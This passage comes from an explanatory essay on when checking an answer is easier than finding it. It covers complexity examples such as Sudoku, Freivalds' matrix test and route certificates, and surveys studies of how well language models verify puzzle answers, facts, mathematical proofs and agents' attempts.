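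But the errors aren't fully independent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, so it seems to have made more errors per move on the larger puzzle. Raju and Netrapalli also found, in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026), that a constant error rate fits the data poorly. They propose that slight inaccuracies in attention build up over the text until the model outputs a wrong token. They tested their formula, which has two adjustable parameters, on three reasoning models with eight repetitive tasks and about 200,000 prompts. It generally predicted accuracy well, but it failed completely in one case.

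Checking can involve just as many small steps. A checker that judges each of the 44,850 pairs in the Facebook example correctly 99.99 percent of the time would accept a correct list only about 1 percent of the time, because a mistake on any pair would make it reject the list.

Later models can handle larger puzzles, but how much larger depends on the puzzle. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, all since superseded, on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of the Towers of Hanoi. On satisfiability, GPT-5 Pro solved every problem up to the sixth level, while most of the others began to fail at the third. If computation alone set the limit, the models would probably rank in a similar order on every puzzle.

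Results also depend on how a model is trained and how the work is divided. In *Planning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer trained to write structured intermediate steps solved the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, even when its training left out 40 percent of the examples. Another system divided the twenty-disk puzzle among many short model calls and completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

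### Agents that run code

The token budget doesn't limit a program that the agent runs, and a few lines of code can perform 10¹⁵ steps. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to measure the models' own reasoning, but someone who just needs a correct verdict has no reason to exclude tools.

Tools can also provide memory. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes models of a different design, with a fixed amount of internal memory, that learned to use external memory. They then solved logic problems on networks of 1,000 points, far larger than the ones they were trained on, but improved less on the Towers of Hanoi.

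Khan and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini on River Crossing puzzles with and without Python. Without it, the model failed on a puzzle with five pairs and a three-seat boat, and sometimes labelled solvable puzzles impossible. With Python, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and four seats. Its first plan was wrong, but it found the mistake by running a simulation and switched to a method that worked. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, was given the same tool and puzzle, but used Python to carry out a flawed plan and returned an invalid list of crossings. It did not detect the error, which the researchers found with their own simulator.

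## When is checking an answer easier than finding it?

In the fourth step of their argument, Sikka and Sikka assume that a reliable check takes about as much computation as solving the problem. This is true of some problems but badly wrong for others, where checking an answer takes a few hundred computational steps but finding one could take longer than any computer would last. The difference often depends on whether the answer contains the evidence that confirms it.

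### Answers that contain their own evidence

A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already printed. The solver fills the empty cells so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. To check a finished grid, a checker reads the nine cells in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and confirms that the printed digits are unchanged. With 30 printed digits, this takes 273 look-ups, while there are about 5 × 10⁴⁸ ways to fill the other 51 cells.

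Answers to satisfiability problems are also easy to check. Suppose the conditions are "*x* or *y*", "not *x*, or *z*" and "not *y*, or not *z*", and the proposed answer is that *x* and *z* are true and *y* is false. The first condition holds because *x* is true, the second because *z* is true, and the third because *y* is false. In graph colouring, the solver gives each point in a network a colour so that no link joins two points of the same colour. Checking the answer means comparing the colours at the two ends of each link.

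| Problem | Possible answers | Steps to check one |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku with 30 printed digits | 5 × 10⁴⁸ | 273 |
| Satisfiability with 300 variables and 1,000 three-part conditions | 2 × 10⁹⁰ | at most 3,000 |
| Colouring 100 points and 250 links with three colours | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 250 |

Finding an answer is easier than the middle column suggests, because good methods rule out most possibilities without trying them. An ordinary computer solves a newspaper Sudoku in a fraction of a second. But nobody knows a method that always solves grids of any size in polynomial time, while the work of checking a solution grows only in proportion to the number of cells.

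All three problems are in NP, and the answer itself serves as the certificate. Nobody has proved that finding such answers has to be hard. This is the P versus NP question, which Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally describes as whether everything efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable. If P equaled NP, checking could still take less computation than solving, but only by a polynomial factor.

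### Checking with random numbers

The product of two matrices doesn't contain such obvious evidence. The straightforward way to check it is to multiply the matrices again, as one would expect from Sikka and Sikka's fourth step, but in the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way.

To test whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, Freivalds' method picks a vector *r* whose entries are randomly 0 or 1. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the final vector with *C* times *r*. If *C* is correct, the two results always agree.

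Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but a solver claims that the last entry is 51. With *r* = (0, 1), *B* times *r* is (6, 8), and *A* times that result is (22, 50). The claimed product times *r* is (22, 51), so the test catches the error. With *r* = (1, 0), both results are (19, 43) and the test misses the error, because the 0 in *r* removes the second column, where the error is. Of the other two possible vectors, (1, 1) catches the error and (0, 0) misses it.

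At least half of all vectors reveal any given error, however large the matrices. Suppose an entry in some column of *C* is wrong. Changing only that column's entry in *r* from 0 to 1 shifts the difference between the two sides by the size of the error, so the two sides must differ for at least one of the two vectors.

Repeating the test with fresh vectors makes a wrong product less likely to pass. After 20 rounds, the probability that it passes is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, and each multiplication takes a million steps. Twenty rounds take 60 million steps, compared with a billion for the schoolbook method. At 100,000 rows and columns, where Sikka and Sikka expect models to fail, the schoolbook method takes about 1,700 times as many steps as the check.

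The test is complete, meaning it always accepts a correct product. It is also sound, meaning it rejects a wrong one, except for that one-in-a-million chance. This holds even if the solver is trying to cheat, as long as it can't predict the vectors. If the test were known to use only (1, 0), a solver could put any numbers in the second column without being detected.

For large enough *n* × *n* matrices, the test is also faster than any known method of multiplying them, because a round takes about *n*² steps and those methods all need a higher power of *n*.

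### Confirming that nothing better exists

In the travelling salesperson problem, how hard it is to check an answer depends on what the solver claims. If the solver claims that a route through 20 cities is under 500 kilometres long, the checker adds up 20 distances and compares the total with 500. The question "Is there a route under 500 kilometres?" is in NP, and the route is the certificate.

A claim that a route is the shortest is also a claim about every other route. It is a coNP claim, which a single shorter route would refute. A checker can use the Held–Karp method to solve the problem from scratch, then compare the two lengths. For 20 cities, this method takes about 4 × 10⁸ steps, while comparing every route takes 19!/2 comparisons. For 40 cities it takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, while adding up the length of a proposed route takes 40. As far as anyone knows, Sikka and Sikka's fourth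 step is right about this kind of claim, at least when the checker has no certificate and can't question the solver.

Some maps have a short certificate that a route is the shortest. A route enters and leaves every city, so it can't be shorter than half the total of every city's distances to its two nearest neighbours. For example, if four cities are at the corners of a square with one-kilometre sides, each city's two distances add up to 2 kilometres. The total is 8 kilometres, so no route is shorter than 4. The route around the edge is exactly 4 kilometres long, so it must be the shortest.

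The same calculation doesn't help much with six cities that form two triangles 100 kilometres apart, each with sides of one kilometre. It shows only that a route must be at least 6 kilometres long, but any route has to cross between the triangles twice, so it must be longer than 200 kilometres. More elaborate certificates can raise the lower bound to the length of the shortest route, but no one has found a kind that stays short for every map.

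A mathematical proof is also a certificate, and it can settle a claim about infinitely many cases. *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives a recent example. Mathematicians had tried for decades to rule out Landau–Siegel zeros, exceptional values that certain functions in number theory might have had. An OpenAI model did so in eight pages, which the mathematician Ben Green then cut to five. An expert can check a proof of that length in a few hours.

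Changing the question can also make the answer easier to check. A delivery company that needs a route under 500 kilometres can ask for one, and then nobody has to confirm that the route is the shortest.

### Recalled facts

Checking a recalled fact is no easier than finding it, because there is nothing to work out. Someone who doesn't know whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra can't calculate the answer, and being told "Canberra" gives them no evidence for it. Finding the capital and checking it take the same single look-up in a reference book, or depend on the same memory if there is no book.

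Some claims take longer to check than to make. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test. Fact-checking an essay may also take longer than writing it.

### Does the difference carry over to language models?

Wei, an AI researcher, thinks that tasks that are easier to check than to solve are very common, and that this is one of the most important ideas in AI. Answering some questions requires reading hundreds of web pages, but a single search can confirm a suggested answer. Preparation can make checking even easier. With an answer key, checking a competition problem is trivial, and a good set of tests can replace hours of reading code. Wei concludes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he calls the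 "verifier's law". He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length one. Here, as with answer keys and tests, an external checker judges the answers. These cases show that some answers are easy to check, but they don't show whether a language model can do the checking itself.

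Wei also says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works, although building it takes engineers years. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not that no unusual sequence of requests would expose another user's messages, because that is a claim about every possible input, much like the claim that no route is shorter.

Models seem to benefit from checking an answer before they solve a problem. Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, told models to do this even if the candidate answer was just "1". In one of their examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the model has to find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is 10 cents. Checking "1" makes the model write out both conditions. If the ball cost $1, the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3, not $1.10. Having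 both conditions in the text makes the model more likely to find the right answer, 5 cents.

This prompt raised the accuracy of eight models, more on mathematics than on graduate-level science questions. It also made their output 22 to 46 percent longer, depending on the benchmark, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. Wu and Yao assume that checking is easier than solving for a language model, partly because most people believe P and NP differ and models reflect most people's views. But reflecting that belief has no bearing on how well a model checks an answer.

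Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, reject the inference from complexity theory that language models should be better at checking answers than at finding them. They argue that the models approximately retrieve text from their training data rather than reason, so a task's complexity "should be irrelevant to LLM performance". On this view, a model gives useful criticism only if its training data included corrections as well as correct answers.

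Kambhampati and colleagues' evidence includes planning problems about stacking blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34 percent of 600 problems. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions but kept the logic the same, it solved 4 percent. Without a worked example, Claude 3 Opus fell from 59 percent to zero. The renaming doesn't affect ordinary planning software. The researchers also report that GPT-4 was no better at checking graph colourings than at producing them.

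These models predate reasoning models, and Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer that writes out its steps can in principle run any algorithm. The experiment is still good evidence that the models relied heavily on familiar wording. It therefore makes plausible a weaker version of the objection, that a model may perform a familiar check well and fail at an unfamiliar one that takes no more computation.

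### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the benefit of checking by how much a solver's accuracy improves when a checker filters its answers. For a solver *f* and a checker *g*, they define the generation-verification gap as

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*û*)]) − *J*(*f*)

Here *J*(*f*) is the average quality of the solver's answers. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, *J*(*f*) is the solver's accuracy. The checker gives each answer a score *û*, and the function *w* turns the score into a weight. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives *f*[*w*(*û*)]. In most of the paper's experiments, *w* is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest, so the checker discards low-scoring answers.

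Suppose a solver answers one question 128 times and is right 32 times. The checker keeps 24 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 25 percent among all the answers to 50 percent among those kept, so the gap is 25 percentage points. A checker that accepted answers by coin toss would have a gap of about zero. The gap is the same measure as Lu and colleagues' verifier gain, except that Song and colleagues calculate it for each question and then average the results.

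They also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. In the example this is 25 out of 75 points, or one third. A solver that is already right 99 percent of the time can gain only one point, so the plain gap would make even a perfect checker look nearly useless.

The researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from models in several families and had each model score its own answers. On mathematics problems, almost no method of checking helped the smallest models. With some methods, such as writing out reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model.

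They then tried two tasks at opposite ends of the scale. One was Sudoku on a grid of only four rows and four columns, which takes 48 look-ups to check. The other was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The results for the Qwen-2 family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, were as follows, with the gaps in percentage points:

| Parameters | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Factual accuracy | Factual gap |
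|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 | 13.9% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 | 29.1% | 0.8 |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 | 41.5% | 0.3 |

On factual questions, checking added almost nothing at any model size, as the Australian example suggests. On Sudoku, filtering tripled the largest model's accuracy to about 26 percent but didn't help the smaller ones. Yet many models too small to benefit on Sudoku did benefit on mathematics, where checking is less obviously easier than solving. Song and colleagues suggest that the training data probably included people checking mathematics but not Sudoku grids. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, but the weaker version of Kambhampati's objection predicts the same pattern. Lu and colleagues also found the largest gains on mathematical and logical tasks.

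The benefit can also vary within a single subject. *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), a study of medical reasoning, found that model checkers were 98 to 100 percent accurate on questions about causes but 20 to 60 percent accurate on a type called compositional grounding. The study concludes that models recognise invalid reasoning more reliably than they produce valid reasoning, because checkers often scored above 70 percent where solvers scored below 50. But that comparison makes the checkers look better than they are, because a checker that rejects every answer is 70 percent accurate if the solver is right only 30 percent of the time.

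### Learning to check without learning to solve

It might seem that a model can't recognise correct answers reliably unless it can also produce them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, proved that this isn't so for one kind of checker. It relies on the fact that a language model gives every possible text a probability. The checker scores an answer *y* to a prompt *x* by how much training has changed its probability:

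*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* ln(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*ref(*y*|*x*))

Here *π* is the trained model, *π*ref is the model before training, and *β* is a positive constant. The checker works with margin *δ* if every correct answer scores at least *δ* higher than every incorrect answer to the same prompt. By the theorem, the checker can work with this margin even if training raises the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most e^(*δ*/*β*).

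We can see why by multiplying the original model's probability of giving each correct answer by e^(*δ*/*β*), then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. Every correct answer now scores exactly *δ* higher than every incorrect one, so the new model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones perfectly. But if *δ* equals *β* and the original model gave a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the new one does so fewer than three times in a trillion.

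The theorem shows only that such a model can exist. It doesn't limit the computation needed to calculate the probabilities, and the construction assumes a way to tell which answers are correct. The theorem therefore doesn't make it easier to confirm that a route is the shortest.

Razin and colleagues compared checking with finding on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that follow the links of a network, visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route takes one look-up per step, but finding a Hamiltonian cycle is among the hardest problems in NP. They trained Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, on networks that were each paired with one correct route and one incorrect route. On new networks, the model scored the correct route higher 99.3 percent of the time. But it generated no correct cycles, even for the networks it had trained on.

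That is strong evidence that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other, though the test was easier than checking usually is. The model had to pick the better of two routes, one of which was always correct, so the result doesn't show how often it would accept a wrong route when judging routes one at a time. The model had also been trained on labelled examples of right and wrong routes, which are similar to the corrections data that Kambhampati and colleagues say a checker needs.

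### Recognising a fact and recalling it

People often recognise a name they couldn't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a similar gap between recognition and recall in language models, contrary to what Song's results on factual questions suggest. They distinguish this gap from the computational one that complexity theory describes, and from an aesthetic one, as when a reader recognises great prose but can't write it.

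Researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, so that no model could have seen them before. They trained eight models on ten paraphrases of each fact and repeatedly tested whether the models could recall the fact and whether they could tell if a stated answer was correct. In every model family, checking improved before recall did, so for a time the models could judge answers that they couldn't yet supply. The gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while checking declined more slowly.

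Checking was less reliable when a fact changed. After training on a new answer, the models stopped giving the old one but still accepted both as correct. The new training data didn't include a statement that the old answer was now wrong, and real news often doesn't include one either.

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. OpenAI's GPT 5.4, since superseded, recalled 45 percent of these facts and correctly judged 73 percent of statements about them as true or false. The 28-point difference overstates its skill at checking, because half the statements were false and guessing would score 50 percent. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest version, judged 39 percent of statements correctly, which is worse than guessing. It refused many requests for a fact but never refused to judge a statement.

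A moderate advantage can still be useful. Suppose two people disagree about the score of a basketball game in 2013 and one of them is right. GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time for games from that period. The researchers calculate from its error rates on such games that if it judged the two claims separately, it would accept only the right one 70 percent of the time and only the wrong one about 2 percent of the time. It would accept both or neither in the remaining cases.

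More reasoning didn't improve recall, and it made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept both true and false statements. At a higher reasoning setting, it accepted 90 percent of true statements, up from 82, but rejected 61 percent of false ones, down from 64. A second model was only a partial safeguard, because GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false stock prices over three times as often as expected by chance.

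Song and colleagues found no gap between their models' ability to recall facts and their ability to check them. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had already seen the facts often enough to recall them as well as they could check them. But the largest model answered only 41 percent of the questions correctly, so this explanation works only if the models knew some of the facts well and the others hardly at all.

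The source of the wrong answers may matter more. Song and colleagues had models judge their own mistakes, whereas Davidson's team made up false statements by altering true ones, such as by changing a stock price by up to 2 percent. A model that wrongly recalls Sydney as the capital of Australia is likely to accept "Sydney" when asked to check it. If GPT 5.4 could spot its own wrong answers as well as it spotted the altered statements, filtering would raise its accuracy on these facts from 45 to about 65 percent. If it accepted all its own wrong answers and still rejected 18 percent of its right ones, filtering would lower its accuracy to 40 percent.

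## How well do models find errors as problems get harder?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, often misjudged answers that a few lines of code can check. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) showed this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, where they had the model judge its own answers to three kinds of problem: combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24 (the Game of 24), colouring small networks, and planning how to stack blocks. The block problems came in the ordinary and disguised versions described earlier.

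After each answer, the researchers used a separate prompt to ask GPT-4 whether it was correct and, if not, what was wrong. If GPT-4 rejected the answer, it tried again with its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, until it accepted an answer or reached 15 rounds. For comparison, the researchers replaced the self-check with a program that always judged answers correctly but reported only whether each one was right.

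| Task | Correct with no check | With self-check | With sound checker | GPT-4's false acceptance rate | GPT-4's false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Stacking blocks | 40% | 55% | 60% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Stacking blocks, disguised names | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

Each task had 100 problems, so the fall from 5 to 3 percent in the Game of 24 could easily be chance. The fall from 16 to 2 percent in graph colouring is too large to be chance, and false rejections explain it. In a separate test of its verdicts, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. The system therefore discarded correct answers and continued until it ran out of rounds or accepted a worse answer. In the same test, GPT-4 accepted 5 correct colourings and 25 wrong ones, so only 17 percent of the colourings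 it accepted were right, compared with 24 percent of all the colourings it saw.

A lack of computation doesn't explain these failures. Checking a colouring takes one comparison per link. Disguising the names in a block problem adds no steps, yet the false rejection rate rose from 15 to 97 percent. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

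GPT-4 is long superseded, so its error rates are a poor guide to current models, but the way the loop failed is still relevant. A system that keeps revising an answer until a checker accepts it needs a low false rejection rate, or it will discard correct answers. Self-checking helped only on the ordinary block problems, where both error rates were below 20 percent.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models reconsider their answers to school arithmetic, common-sense and general-knowledge questions. Stechly and colleagues describe the improvements found in such studies as brittle at best, and note that adding missing general information to the original prompt produced some of the same improvements without any self-criticism.

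### Hard problems and strong solvers

Those experiments compared different tasks. To study the effect of difficulty within a subject, Zhou and colleagues collected 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in verbal reasoning from 12 benchmarks. Each of their 15 models attempted every problem 64 times, and they measured how easy a problem was by the average success rate across the models. Every model then judged up to eight of each model's answers to each problem, half of them correct where possible.

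As problems got harder, the checkers rejected more correct answers in all three subjects, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues found that checkers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so a checker that gets the problem wrong will reject a correct answer. When GPT-4o falsely rejected an answer to a hard problem, its own solution contained a mistake 39 percent of the time.

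This habit can make a checker less accurate than a coin toss. Suppose a question has three options, and the checker always picks one of the two wrong ones at random. It rejects every correct answer, because the answer never matches its own. It accepts half of the wrong answers, because it picks the same wrong option as the solver half the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct answers (0 percent) and on wrong ones (50 percent), is 25 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. On the hardest verbal reasoning problems, the checkers' balanced accuracy fell below 50 percent.

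Errors were harder to catch when the solver was stronger. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68 percent of the mathematical errors that Llama-3.1-8B made, but only 17 percent of those that the stronger Qwen3-32B made. The comparison used only problems that every solver had got wrong at least once, so the gap wasn't simply due to stronger solvers failing on harder problems. Weak solvers more often contradicted themselves, made basic arithmetic mistakes or gave no final answer, while strong solvers more often made one early mistake, such as missing a case, and reasoned consistently from it.

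This strongly affects precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. If Qwen2.5-72B accepted 95 percent of right answers from both solvers, and each solver was right half the time, precision would be 75 percent for the weaker solver's answers and 53 percent for the stronger solver's, barely above the 50 percent expected with no check.

Using a stronger model as the checker doesn't always help. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the checker's ability to solve them, but on hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65 percent. For example, on problems that the average model solved 20 to 30 percent of the time, Qwen3-32B was right in about 60 percent of its attempts and Qwen2.5-72B in about 40 percent, but they were about equally good as checkers. Filtering answers with GPT-4o raised accuracy on the hardest problems by at most 10 percentage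 points, hardly more than filtering with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Checking helped most with weak or middling solvers on easier problems. On one such set, it cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

Zhou and colleagues found no simple threshold of difficulty beyond which a checker stopped finding errors, because its success also depended on which solver had made them. On the same problems, the same checker caught most of one solver's errors and few of another's. As problems got harder, checkers mainly got worse at recognizing right answers, and a checker could reject every right answer while still catching every error. Even on hard mathematics problems, checkers did better than chance.

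However, the lack of a trend in error detection may not apply to reasoning models. The researchers tested two, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in their "thinking" modes, and both caught fewer errors as problems got harder. Most leading models now reason at length before answering, so the result from these two models may describe them better than the main result does.

### Grading mathematical proofs

A checker can't judge a proof just by comparing final answers, because a proof may reach the right conclusion through a step that doesn't follow. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *Hard2Verify* from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems. Human annotators, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent over 500 hours checking the 1,860 steps and marked 780 of them wrong, including any step that relied on an earlier mistake.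 Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct at every step.

The researchers tested 29 checkers on these solutions. On whole solutions, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 90 percent and Llama-3.3-70B only 57 percent. The weak checkers accepted nearly every step. Llama's scores on individual steps imply that it accepted 98 percent of the correct ones and caught only about 10 percent of the wrong ones. On hard problems with a short answer, Zhou and colleagues' checkers had mainly made the opposite error, rejecting correct solutions. The difference is probably because a checker reading a proof has no final answer to compare with its own, so it accepts anything in which it sees no error.

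GPT-5's balanced accuracy fell to 71 percent when it had to name the first wrong step, so it sometimes rejected a flawed solution without finding the first error. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score individual steps, scored 78.3 out of 100 at finding the first error on an older benchmark and 37.3 on this newer one. The newer benchmark has harder problems and stronger solvers, so it's unclear which caused the drop.

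In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three sets of olympiad proofs graded by human experts. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6 percent for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models' main weakness was again accepting flawed proofs. Their false acceptance rate was on average 13.3 points higher than the larger models', while their false rejection rate differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a checker repeated the faulty inference and approved it. At other times it noticed a gap, filled it with its own argument, and accepted the proof as if the solver had supplied it.

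Naik and colleagues then used an AI coding agent to search for better prompts. One told the checker to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial, which used the checker's habit of filling gaps to test the proof. The search produced 12 prompts for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model found the right error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs with at least one of these prompts, compared with 108 using the strictest prompt alone. The agent had tuned the prompts on those same proofs, and some prompts made the model reject up to 37 percent of correct proofs. But the result suggests that the model could do nearly all of these checks and usually missed an error because its prompt didn't make it look in the right way.

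A combination of prompts tuned to balance wrongly accepted proofs against wrongly rejected ones raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on one dataset from 75.5 to 85.2 percent. Stricter instructions alone could make grading worse. One prompt that required step-by-step grading made all the models reject more correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell the most.

Giving models a reference solution makes grading easier but does not make it reliable. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 attempted proofs, each alongside a correct proof. Human graders had passed about a third of the attempts. When two of the three models had to accept a proof, humans had passed 74 percent of the accepted proofs. Requiring all three to accept raised this to 86 percent, but the share of human-passed proofs that were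 rejected rose from 9 to 22 percent.

More expensive checkers did no better in this setting. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking the whole sample cost 32 cents with GPT-OSS-120B and over 32 dollars with Claude Opus 4.7. A checker that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5 percent of the time. Grayzel suggests that the reference solution does work that a checker would otherwise have to do itself. That would also explain why Naik and colleagues, who gave no reference solution, found that larger models were better.

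Giving a proof a mark is harder than deciding whether it passes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in official solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and asked models to mark 48 altered solutions from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance agreement, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two human experts agreed at 0.76. No model scored above 0.53 without a reference solution, and none reached 0.70 with both a reference solution and a marking scheme. Some models were far too generous, with Kimi K2.5 giving over two marks too many on average. Six problems are a small base for general conclusions, but models without a reference solution fell well short of the experts.

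Generous marking is easy to miss when the solver is strong. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on the MathArena evaluations, compares automated and human-reviewed scores for proofs from the 2026 US olympiad. GPT-5.4's proofs earned 95.2 percent after human review, and the automated judges gave them 95 to 96 percent. This close match is weak evidence of good grading, because a judge that gave every proof full marks would have been only about five points too high. When grading some other solvers' proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 made significant errors and gave higher scores than the human graders did.

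### Training models to check

Prompts can only draw out what a model is already able to do. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models in two ways, each for 1,000 steps. In one, a model attempted mathematics problems and received a reward when its answer matched the answer key. In the other, it judged its own earlier solutions, half of them right and half wrong, and received a reward for a correct verdict. The researchers then had every version judge solutions by another model. Their accuracy was as follows:

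| Parameters | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to solve problems did not improve the smallest model's checking and made the middle-sized model worse at it. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't get better at checking by getting better at solving. But training the largest model to solve problems improved its checking almost as much as training it to check did, so the conclusion may not hold for the much larger models in general use.

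Learning to check, by contrast, made all three models good solvers. On six mathematics benchmarks, their average accuracy was within two points of that of the models trained to solve, and the largest model used about a quarter as many tokens. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), DeepSeek combined the two skills by training a model to grade proofs and using its grades to reward a model that wrote them.

Chen and colleagues' method needs an answer key to label the solutions. They also left out problems on which all of a model's attempts were wrong. Each model therefore practised checking only on problems it could sometimes solve, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill extends to problems it can't solve at all.

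### Choosing among an agent's attempts

Sometimes a checker only has to pick the best of several attempts. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*. Their checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the records of two attempts at a task and rates each from 1 to 20. The method averages all 20 possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using only the most likely one. If the model assigned a probability of 60 percent to 15 and 40 percent to 16, the score would be 15.4. This avoids ties, which occurred in 27 percent of comparisons when a checker gave only whole numbers.

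In one case, two agents each rewrote a slow database query. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and confirmed that the results matched. The other tested its version only on a new database it had created, and its answer was wrong. Finer scores helped the checker overall, but they also turned some ties into mistakes. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the checker rated the attempts equally in 88 of 100 trials and preferred the right one in 12. With averaged scores on the longer scale, it preferred the right attempt in 77 trials and the wrong one in 23.

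On Terminal-Bench, a set of long tasks that agents complete by typing commands, the checker rated a successful attempt above a failed one about 73 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the settings. Guessing would give 50 percent. Averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised the figure from 74.7 to 77.5 percent, but each additional evaluation helped less. Kwok and colleagues attribute these diminishing returns to biases that recur across evaluations of harder examples.

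| Benchmark | Average single attempt | Checker's choice | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five attempts | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, three attempts | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

The checker achieved 38 percent of the possible improvement on Terminal-Bench and 25 percent on SWE-Bench, which consists of real software faults to repair. These are useful gains from a fairly old and inexpensive model. But the method always chooses an attempt, so when every attempt has failed, it returns a failed one. To warn the user, a checker would also have to judge whether the best attempt was good enough.

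### Errors planted in policy papers

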